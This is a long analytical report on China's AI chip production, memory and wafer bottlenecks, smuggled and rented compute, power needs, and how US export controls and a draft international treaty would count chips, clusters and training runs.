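Most of the gap in 2026 comes from memory supply, but by 2028 chip speed matters almost as much. Even with as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei would produce only a ninth as much computing power in 2028. Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, but it would need more wafers from SMIC, whose output could then become the bottleneck.

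The forecast for 2028 depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. The chip was first reported to have a terabyte, but Nvidia may cut this to as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce worldwide. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. With more memory on each chip, Nvidia would have less computing power per gigabyte and could make fewer chips from its HBM supply. Huawei has brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, according to Peddie. A faster chip would narrow the gap in computing power per gigabyte, but Huawei would still need memory for it.

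Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, but it still makes far too few chips to match Nvidia. If it used only Chinese HBM, its output by this measure would equal 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

### Why forecasts disagreed about 2025

The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, but Huawei shipped about 812,000.

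| Forecast | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 on CXMT's HBM alone | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

The low estimates are probably low because they left out foreign parts. Counting only what SMIC could make would omit the dies Huawei got from TSMC, and counting only the chips that Chinese memory could support would omit its stockpile of Samsung memory. SemiAnalysis counted both foreign sources and came within 1 percent of the shipments figure. McGuire cites a lower SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the September article gives a similar range for 2026, after the foreign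 memory has run out.

Chip counts also don't reflect differences in performance between chip models. SemiAnalysis expected 653,000 of the 2025 chips to be 910Cs and the other 152,000 to be mostly the older 910B, which has only one logic die. Together they equal about 550,000 H100e. McGuire's high case has nearly the same number of chips, 800,000, but all are 910Cs, so it would equal about 610,000 H100e.

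McGuire's high case was therefore close to the truth for 2025, although he presented it as double the highest public estimates. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure is halfway between his two cases. He expected Huawei's computing power to fall to 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2027 in the median case and 2 percent in the high case, because Nvidia would make more and better chips. Epoch AI started from memory supply and McGuire from assumed production totals, but both put Huawei's computing power in 2026 at a few percent of Nvidia's.

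SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM has also held up well. It expected CXMT to make enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, and Epoch AI now expects enough for 240,000. But SemiAnalysis's forecast for Huawei's total was much too low. It expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM, and didn't expect the company to sell so many units of a chip with slower memory.

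### Other Chinese chipmakers

At least nine other Chinese companies have sold AI chips in quantity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up their sales to date, but its figures for several of the smaller companies run only to mid-2025.

| Company | Chips sold | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
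| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

The other companies have sold nearly as many chips as Huawei but less than a third as much computing power, because their average chip provides only 0.17 H100e. In 2026 alone, Huawei will make chips with about as much computing power as all the Chinese-made chips in the table combined.

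Cambricon is trying to grow fastest, with a target of 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If these are as powerful as its earlier chips, they would add about 130,000 H100e. But the companies draw on the same limited supplies of wafers and memory. A wafer that SMIC gives to Cambricon can't go to Huawei, and T-Head and Cambricon are both testing CXMT's new HBM3E.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing output. If that share holds in 2026, all Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million H100e, a little under 5 percent of Nvidia's total.

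### How much power the chips need

Huawei's campus at Horinger runs about 476 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and the planned building there with Ascend 950DTs would run 274. Dividing a year's chip output by these figures gives the power needed to run it. At Horinger's efficiency, Huawei's 2026 output needs:

880,000 H100e ÷ 476 H100e per MW = 1,850 MW

That is 11 campuses the size of Horinger. At the planned building's efficiency, the same output needs 3.2 GW.

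China added 543 GW of nameplate capacity in 2025, enough to generate 115 GW on average. The last column of the table compares this average with the chips' total power use, adding 20 percent for cooling and losses to the lower estimate and 40 percent to the higher one.

| Chips to run | Computing power (H100e) | IT power at Horinger's efficiency | IT power at the planned building's efficiency | Share of average output from plants added in 2025 |
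|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 1.8 GW | 3.2 GW | 2–4% |
| All Chinese 2026 output | 1.1 million | 2.3 GW | 4.0 GW | 2–5% |
| Ten times Huawei's 2026 output | 8.8 million | 18 GW | 32 GW | 19–39% |
| As much as Nvidia's 2026 output | 23 million | 48 GW | 84 GW | 50–102% |

China's AI computing is limited by its supply of chips. Adding power plants twice as fast would not let China run more Ascend chips, because it already has enough power for all of them. If CXMT doubled its HBM output, Huawei could make another 240,000 chips, which would need less than half a gigawatt. AI doesn't need priority for the new electricity either, since a tenth of the average output from the plants added in 2025 could run at least two and a half times as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026.

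The last row shows that power would matter if China had the chips. To match Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips at its current mix, 26 times as many as it does. Running them would take between half and all of the average power output that China added in a record year, and the next year's chips would need as much again. Because little of the added capacity is firm, data centers on this scale would also need many more coal plants or batteries.

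Nvidia's output is large enough to strain the American grid, whereas Huawei's hardly affects China's. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the chips Nvidia produces in 2026 would need about 20 GW of IT power. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, but most of the largest sites are in the United States, where developers can expect to add only about 62 GW for data centers by 2028.

### Whether China makes more chips than analysts think

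The Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's 2025 chip output was too low by a factor of four. If Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 were too low by the same factor, Huawei would make 3.5 million H100e, about 15 percent of Nvidia's output. The chip restrictions would then look much less effective, but electricity still wouldn't be the scarce input, because China could easily supply the 7 to 13 GW of IT power those chips would need.

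Analysts' earlier mistakes are also a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make, because the unexpected chips of 2025 contained so many foreign parts, and Huawei can use its stockpile of those only once. The 950PR is better evidence that analysts underrate Chinese companies, since Huawei got around the memory shortage with a part that China can make.

Hidden capacity could be another source of error. Patel and colleagues describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and operates through other companies, and they cite reports that these could produce more than SMIC in 2026. China's second-largest chipmaker, Hua Hong, was also preparing to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The factories and Hua Hong would add logic dies, but Huawei already has more of those than it has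 memory to match. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its leading-edge dies.

Hidden memory production would matter more. Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand and, as Downing notes, hasn't said who makes the memory. An undisclosed factory could be supplying some of it. But if Huawei had a large secret source, it would have little reason to ask customers to find their own memory or admit that it can't meet demand. High prices also make it costly to hold chips back.

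CXMT has the most obvious room to expand, because it uses less than a tenth of its wafers for HBM. Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026) quotes the view that state support and a large capital market let Chinese memory makers expand much faster than foreign ones. Beijing could press CXMT to give up profitable ordinary memory for HBM, and SemiAnalysis's forecast already assumes some of this pressure. Raising the overall yield from 25 to 50 percent would double the number of good stacks without using more wafers. CXMT would still need new equipment to convert its production lines, and the extra memory would take months to reach finished chips.

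Even if China has too few chips overall, it could still concentrate them on one project. A 90-day training run about ten times the size of LongCat-2.0's would take 50,000 to 146,500 Ascend 910Cs, or between an eighth and a third of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

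## What could ease the chip shortage by 2030

Imports are the fastest way for China to get many more AI chips, but Beijing is holding back most imports. Chinese factories could make enough chips by about 2030 for electricity to matter, but only under optimistic assumptions. A power shortage in the United States would narrow the gap between the two countries sooner, but would close it only if at least three-quarters of American chips sat idle.

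### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their chips had about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s. The figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, but not smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

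Counting chips by location gives China a higher share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. This estimate includes all the chips China makes itself and uses customs records, which can reveal chips that Nvidia never sold to a Chinese customer. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

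Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between the two shares. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world total. The smaller Chinese chipmakers add roughly another 1 percent.

The smuggling estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100e, half of it in a single case involving the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected shipments, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000. Nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect, so the combined 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true figure is at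 the top of that range, most of the computing power in China at the end of 2025 was smuggled.

ChinaTalk also counts rented chips, which makes its total much larger.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
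| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, came to nearly the same total. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

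Even if all the chips in China were as inefficient as those at Huawei's Horinger campus, 1.8 million H100 equivalents would draw less than 4 GW of IT power.

### Legal imports

When Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, McGuire calculated that three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies shared them equally, each could have built a data center about three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

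Far fewer than three million chips arrived. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each that summer, though their US licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each. If each H200 sold for $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales before it stopped shipping would amount to about 80,000 chips.

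Beijing is the main obstacle. China's economic planning agency decides on each purchase separately and wants companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

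AsiaOne attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology. In 2025 McGuire thought China was refusing the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Washington has since approved a better chip, but Beijing still blocks most imports, so AsiaOne's explanation now fits better.

The stored chips would add 600,000 H100e, about two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. Including servers and networking equipment, they would draw roughly 0.8 GW, and three million H100e would draw about 4 GW. China has that much power available, and some of its data centers already have power but no chips. Abundant electricity would therefore help China install imported chips quickly, but Beijing would still have to allow the imports.

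### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has given China more computing power than legal H200 sales have. Epoch AI estimates that it brought in 480,000 H100e in 2025, nearly as much as Huawei produced that year and three times as much as in 2024. About half of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so China's best chips for training may well be ones it can't legally buy.

It is hard to say whether this growth will continue. American investigators have broken up several large operations, but small buyers still get chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 through purchases hidden inside much larger contracts. Even if smugglers brought in 1.3 million H100e a year, the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, the chips would need less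 than 2 GW of power.

### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips are China's largest single source of computing power. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance. Rented chips run on other countries' electricity, so China's power surplus doesn't help Chinese companies train models on them.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong when the chips are all at one site, because they have to exchange results constantly with each other but not with the company in China. A more serious obstacle, raised by a reader of the article, is that Chinese law restricts sending users' data abroad.

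The US rule of 19 November 2026 on rented computing power threatens this source. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses overseas access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed sources.

A rough calculation suggests that Moonshot depends on rented chips more than most. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up 37 percent of China's total. If development time depended only on computing power, losing 37 percent of that power would stretch six months of development to nine and a half. Stretching it to 12 months would require losing half.

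Some Chinese companies are already releasing models late. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.5 among the delayed models. It attributes the delays to the new rule and to measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The article appeared a week after the rule took effect, so the rule alone is unlikely to explain delays that had already happened.

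If China lost all its rented computing power, replacing it would take 1.2 years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. Those chips would draw 2 to 4 GW, which China could easily supply.

### Chinese production in 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of chips that use Chinese HBM to grow faster after 2028. CXMT's HBM capacity could increase tenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030.

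Epoch AI also considers a more optimistic case, in which Chinese companies start two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so Huawei would be far behind even if Nvidia's output didn't grow for the next two years.

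Other forecasts put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by then. The third row of the table scales the optimistic case down to that level. The second row shows 2028 if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

| Scenario | Huawei's output in that year (H100e) | IT power at Horinger's efficiency | IT power at its planned building's efficiency |
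|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 23 GW | 40 GW |
| 2030, 1.4 million memory wafers a month | 8–13 million | 18–26 GW | 31–46 GW |
| 2030, 2 million memory wafers a month | 12–18 million | 25–38 GW | 44–66 GW |

Electricity would matter in the scenario in the last row. BloombergNEF expects all Chinese data centers to draw an average of about 38 GW in 2030, and the chips Huawei makes that year could need that much or more. Chips made in 2030 should be more efficient than today's, so their actual demand is probably toward the lower end of the range. But the chips Huawei makes the next year would need power too.

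The optimistic case also needs many more logic chips, and their supply could easily replace memory as the limit. At 25 Ascend 950s per wafer, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, before counting any packaging losses. China reportedly hopes to make 100,000 wafers a month, but phone makers and Huawei's rivals also want those wafers.

### LogicFolding and EUV machines

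Huawei's main plan for getting around its outdated factories is LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on top of another. Signals then travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the chip. Huawei says its first phone chip to use the method has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area and uses 41 percent less power. It doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend AI chip until 2030. By 2031, it wants two layers of 5 nm-class logic to match the density of a 1.4 nm process.

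AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would have two good dies, compared with only about 1 percent of stacks of 800 mm² dies. Manufacturers can avoid much of this waste by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but they may still damage dies in the process. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack 1.6 nm dies in 2028.

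LogicFolding makes each chip faster, but a chip with two layers uses twice as much silicon, so it would do little to raise total output if wafers are short. It would help Huawei with the communication problems of very large clusters, since a job would need fewer chips.

An EUV machine would let SMIC print fine patterns in fewer steps, which would raise its yields and output, giving China more chips to power. But SMIC could also make denser chips, which would use less electricity per calculation. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to have such machines until after 2030.

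### Models that need less memory bandwidth

New algorithms could ease the shortage sooner than new factories. If developers found ways to run leading models well on slower memory such as LPDDR, Huawei could use that memory in more of its chips. It probably used LPDDR in the Ascend 950PR, but its published plans through 2029 include no other chip of this kind.

China's output would then depend on its supply of logic wafers, which analysts estimate at 20,000 to 60,000 advanced wafers a month for 2026. If Huawei got all of them and made 14 to 25 Ascend 950s from each, it could produce 1.7 to 9 million H100e a year, before packaging losses. The top of that range is ten times Huawei's actual output, and running that much hardware would take about 33 GW at the efficiency of Horinger's planned building.

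This route could make China's electricity useful soonest because it requires no new generation of chipmaking machines, but nobody can say when that would happen. Epoch AI points out that the same advances would ease Nvidia's memory shortage, so they would raise China's total more than they would improve its position relative to the United States.

### If American chips outrun American power

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google's chips are adding to the supply from Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. American power supply is growing much more slowly, so Elon Musk may be right that companies will soon have more chips than they can turn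 on.

The table shows what share of American chips would have to sit idle for China to match the United States. The last two rows are based on the assumption that 72 percent of Nvidia's output goes to the United States, which is that country's share of computing power since 2022. Those rows exclude Google's and Amazon's chips.

| Comparison | United States | China | American chips that would have to be idle |
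|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power since 2022, by location | 72% of the world total | 10% | 86% |
| Chips made in 2026 | 16.6 million H100e | 1.1 million H100e | 93% |
| Nvidia's 2028 output against Huawei's optimistic 2030 output | 72 million H100e | 12–18 million H100e | 75–83% |

Morgan Stanley's forecasts imply a much smaller power shortage, of 34 percent of the power needed by 2028 and 45 to 48 percent by 2029. If 48 percent of all American chips were idle, the United States would still have almost four times as much computing power as China. That scenario overstates the effect, because the shortage applies only to new data centers.

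Delays in switching on new chips also seem unlikely to erase the American lead in computing power. The United States gets about 15 times as much computing power from the chips of 2026 as China does. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, American companies would lose that advantage only if they fell three years behind while China had no such delay. Morgan Stanley's figures suggest a delay of 15 to 18 months, at most half as long.

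### What the United States could do with spare chips

Morgan Stanley estimates a power shortage of 32 GW in 2028, which could idle 27 to 31 million H100e at the efficiency of Colossus 2. That is about ten times China's computing power from all sources, so it matters a great deal where those chips would go. Some would never be made, because companies without power would order fewer.

American companies could replace old chips with new ones. H100s provide about 700 H100e per megawatt and the chips at Colossus 2 about 1,175, so upgrading a site from H100s to those chips would raise its computing power by two-thirds without a larger grid connection. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. Even half that gain would let the United States keep adding computing power for some time with the electricity it already has. Companies could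 also run each chip more slowly, which usually reduces power use by a larger percentage than speed.

They could also send chips to countries with spare power. The United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. According to McGuire, those chips have half the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. China still couldn't use them if the new limits on renting hold.

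Selling China the chips that American customers can't power would do the most to support the argument that abundant electricity can offset chip restrictions. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters must certify that sales to China won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers, as IFP, a US think tank, explains. This condition restricts sales during a chip shortage, but exporters could meet it easily if American customers had stopped ordering because they lacked power. A long American power shortage would therefore remove one legal barrier to selling chips to China, the country best able to power them, though the US government could still refuse the licenses on security grounds.

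### When power would become decisive

Electricity could replace chips as the limit on China's AI computing around the end of 2030 at the earliest. China may have about 200 GW of spare firm capacity by then. If AI data centers could use half of it, and cooling and other overheads added 30 percent to IT power, they could run 21 to 37 million H100e at today's efficiency. China now has about 1.8 million. It would approach 21 million by the end of 2030 only if memory makers reached two million wafers a month and SMIC kept up. Under Epoch AI's main forecast, in which Huawei makes about a million H100e in 2028, chips would still be the limit well into the 2030s.

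Electricity would decide the contest with the United States only if both countries had more chips than they could power. Each country's computing power would then equal its electricity multiplied by the efficiency of its chips. American developers can expect to add 83 to 88 GW by 2029. To match the computing power this would support, China would need 2.5 times as much electricity with chips like those at Horinger, or 4.3 times as much with the Ascend 950DT, which gives a range of 205 to 380 GW.

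That is more than the margin that China's official plan implies for 2030. The plants China added in 2025 can generate 115 GW on average, so China would need roughly two to three more years of building at that record pace, with all of the new power going to AI. It could do this if it had the chips, but each new Nvidia generation that widens the efficiency gap would raise the power China needs.

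## What AI rules would have to count if weak chips can be combined

Rules meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous AI system would have to cover almost every weak chip in China, because fewer than a thousand of them could exceed the strictest proposed limit within three months. Rules meant only to keep the United States ahead can leave out small groups of weak chips and focus on China's total supply. The offset argument's second conclusion, that controlling the best chips covers too little, is therefore right for rules against dangerous training but mostly wrong for rules that protect the US lead, and China's spare electricity makes little difference to either.

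### Relative and absolute aims

The covered quantity of an AI regime is what the regime counts, such as chips or training runs, and how much of it the rules must cover to work. This quantity depends on the regime's purpose.

A regime with a relative aim is meant to keep one side ahead of another, so each side's share of the world's computing power matters. If officials lost track of a tenth of the computing power in China, or about 180,000 H100e, they would be missing less than 1 percent of the world's total, so the United States would still be far ahead.

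A regime with an absolute aim is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. It fails if any uncounted group of chips is large enough to train a forbidden system, however small its share of the world's total. The same 180,000 H100e could reach the strictest limit discussed below in about five hours.

Jensen Huang and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed partly because they had different aims in mind. Huang was talking about an absolute amount of computing power when he claimed that China had already passed the threshold for dangerous uses. Patel replied that more computing power always helps, which matters most when two sides are competing.

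US export controls mostly aim to limit China's computing power relative to that of the United States. The January 2026 rule ties the number of chips sold to China to the number sold at home. Exporters must also certify that these sales won't divert factory capacity from American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further by counting a country's whole fleet of chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota for a single country at about 790 million TPP, which is roughly 50,000 H100e. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

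*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers know how to do so safely. The treaty would limit clusters and training runs, monitor chip factories and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

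### Limits per chip

Since October 2023, US controls have set limits on individual chips. Exporters to China need a license, which officials deny by default, for any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023). That is about 0.3 H100e. The limit drops to 1,600 TPP if the chip's performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92.

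BIS added the density test to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together equal a restricted one, which is the kind of substitution the offset argument describes. A designer can stay below the limits only by spreading a modest amount of computing power over a large area of silicon, which makes each unit of computing power more expensive.

Nvidia's H20 fell below the chip performance thresholds in the 2023 US export rule. It has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 and a die of about 814 mm², which gives a performance density of 2.9. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, but the rule did not limit how many a company could buy. Washington began requiring licenses for the H20 only in April 2025.

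TPP also leaves out memory. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, so it's good at generating text despite its slow arithmetic. The January 2026 rule partly addresses this. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second as well as a low enough TPP, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

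Chip designers have exploited such limits before. The 2022 controls included a limit on how fast data could move between chips, and Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay within it, as CSET explains. BIS dropped that limit in 2023, and the revised rule covers many more products, including fast gaming chips and slower data center chips.

Limits on individual chips can't stop a buyer from combining weaker ones. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls themselves provide no way to prevent this. The controls also don't apply to chips that China makes for itself. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 2023 limit, but Huawei doesn't need an American license to sell it in China.

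Per-chip limits still help with a relative aim, because they force Chinese companies to use more chips, more power and larger networks for the same work. They do little for an absolute aim, because a buyer who needs only a few hundred H100e can easily tolerate the inefficiency.

### Limits per cluster

Cluster limits deal with substitution directly. They apply to the combined speed of all the chips that work together, so ten weak chips count as much as one chip ten times as fast.

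Whether a cluster crosses a computing threshold can depend on the number format. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Horinger campus at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which is above the threshold, but half that with 16-bit numbers, which is below it. TPP avoids this problem because it accounts for bit length.

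The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power sets its limit by summed TPP. The limit is about 758 H100e and applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers" that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit just by dividing one system among several buildings. But the license requirement covers only chips that US rules already classify as advanced, and a Chinese company can still rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators.

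That limit suits a relative aim, because 758 H100e running at 30 percent of peak speed would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times the size of the run for Meituan's LongCat-2.0. It is too high for an absolute aim, since the same chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in about 51 days.

The draft's cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents. It applies to chips in the same place, chips connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, and chips that work on the same task over any network. Each country would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into a registered facility that foreign inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

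A cluster exceeds the limit if its summed TPP is above 253,184 or its total memory is above 1,280 GB, the amounts in 16 H100s. The memory test greatly reduces the number of weak chips a cluster can contain before it exceeds the limit. The table uses each chip's listed specifications, with the 80 GB version of the A100 and the 32 GB version of the V100.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Chips that exceed the TPP limit | Chips that exceed the memory limit | Largest group below both limits |
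|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 | 16 chips, 16 H100e |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 107 | 14 | 13 chips, 1.9 H100e |
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 51 | 17 | 16 chips, 5.0 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 32 | 9 | 8 chips, 4.0 H100e |
| V100 | 2,000 | 32 GB | 127 | 41 | 40 chips, 5.1 H100e |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 | 47 chips, 15.7 H100e |

If the draft counted only speed, a company could keep 106 H20s in one unregistered room. With the memory test, it could keep only 13, which have about an eighth of the computing power of 16 H100s. The draft is therefore stricter on weak data center chips than on strong ones. Gaming chips have little memory for their speed, so they reach the TPP limit first.

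Scher and colleagues included memory in their limit to prevent illicit training on many small clusters in different places. An evader would need about 433 H100e, running at 30 percent of peak speed, to reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Staying below the limit at each location would take 28 separate groups of H100s, 108 of Ascend 950DTs or 223 of H20s. The real numbers would be higher because slow connections between the groups would waste much of the chips' time.

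Such a network would be illegal under the draft, which counts chips working on the same task as one cluster. But inspectors would have to discover that the chips were working together, so the draft also restricts research into methods for training across scattered sites.

### Limits per training run

A limit on training computation applies equally to weak and strong chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations is the same size whether a company uses H100s for a week or V100s for a year.

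The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers have released many of these publicly, and no treaty could recall those.

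The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is:

time = operations in the run ÷ (H100e × 989 trillion operations per second × share of peak speed)

Horinger has 81,000 H100e. At 30 percent of peak speed, it would reach the ban in half a day:

10²⁴ ÷ (81,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 41,600 seconds, or 11.6 hours

The table repeats the calculation for other limits. The last two columns show the smallest cluster, also running at 30 percent of peak speed, that could reach each limit in 90 days, and the IT power that cluster would need at Horinger's efficiency.

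| Limit | Operations | Time at Horinger | H100e needed for 90 days | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring starts | 10²² | 7 minutes | 4 | 0.01 MW |
| Draft treaty, ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 69 minutes | 43 | 0.1 MW |
| Draft treaty, ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 12 hours | 433 | 0.9 MW |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for developers | 10²⁵ | 5 days | 4,300 | 9 MW |
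| California's SB 53, "frontier" models | 10²⁶ | 48 days | 43,000 | 91 MW |

Even if bad software held Horinger's chips to 8 percent of peak speed, about what Meituan seems to have achieved, they would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than two days. LongCat-2.0 took roughly 10²⁵ operations, so Chinese developers have probably already exceeded the limit tenfold on Chinese chips.

More electricity would change little. A cluster that could break the ban in 90 days needs less than a megawatt, which the United States or almost any other country could supply. If Huawei doubled Horinger's chips and power, the campus would reach 10²⁴ operations in six hours instead of 12, but the limit would be just as hard to enforce.

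A limit on single training runs is a poor measure for a relative aim. A country could complete hundreds of runs just below the limit, or use its chips to run many copies of a finished model, the work weak chips do best. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they thought the models of 2025 were not capable enough to advance superintelligence research much on their own. They write that if existing models could do so, rules would also have to cover running models, and monitoring would become more invasive.

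Regulators in every jurisdiction also lack an independent technical way to check how many operations a developer has used. The EU threshold, like the American one before it, depends on figures that companies report themselves, as Ansari notes. Software can recognize AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

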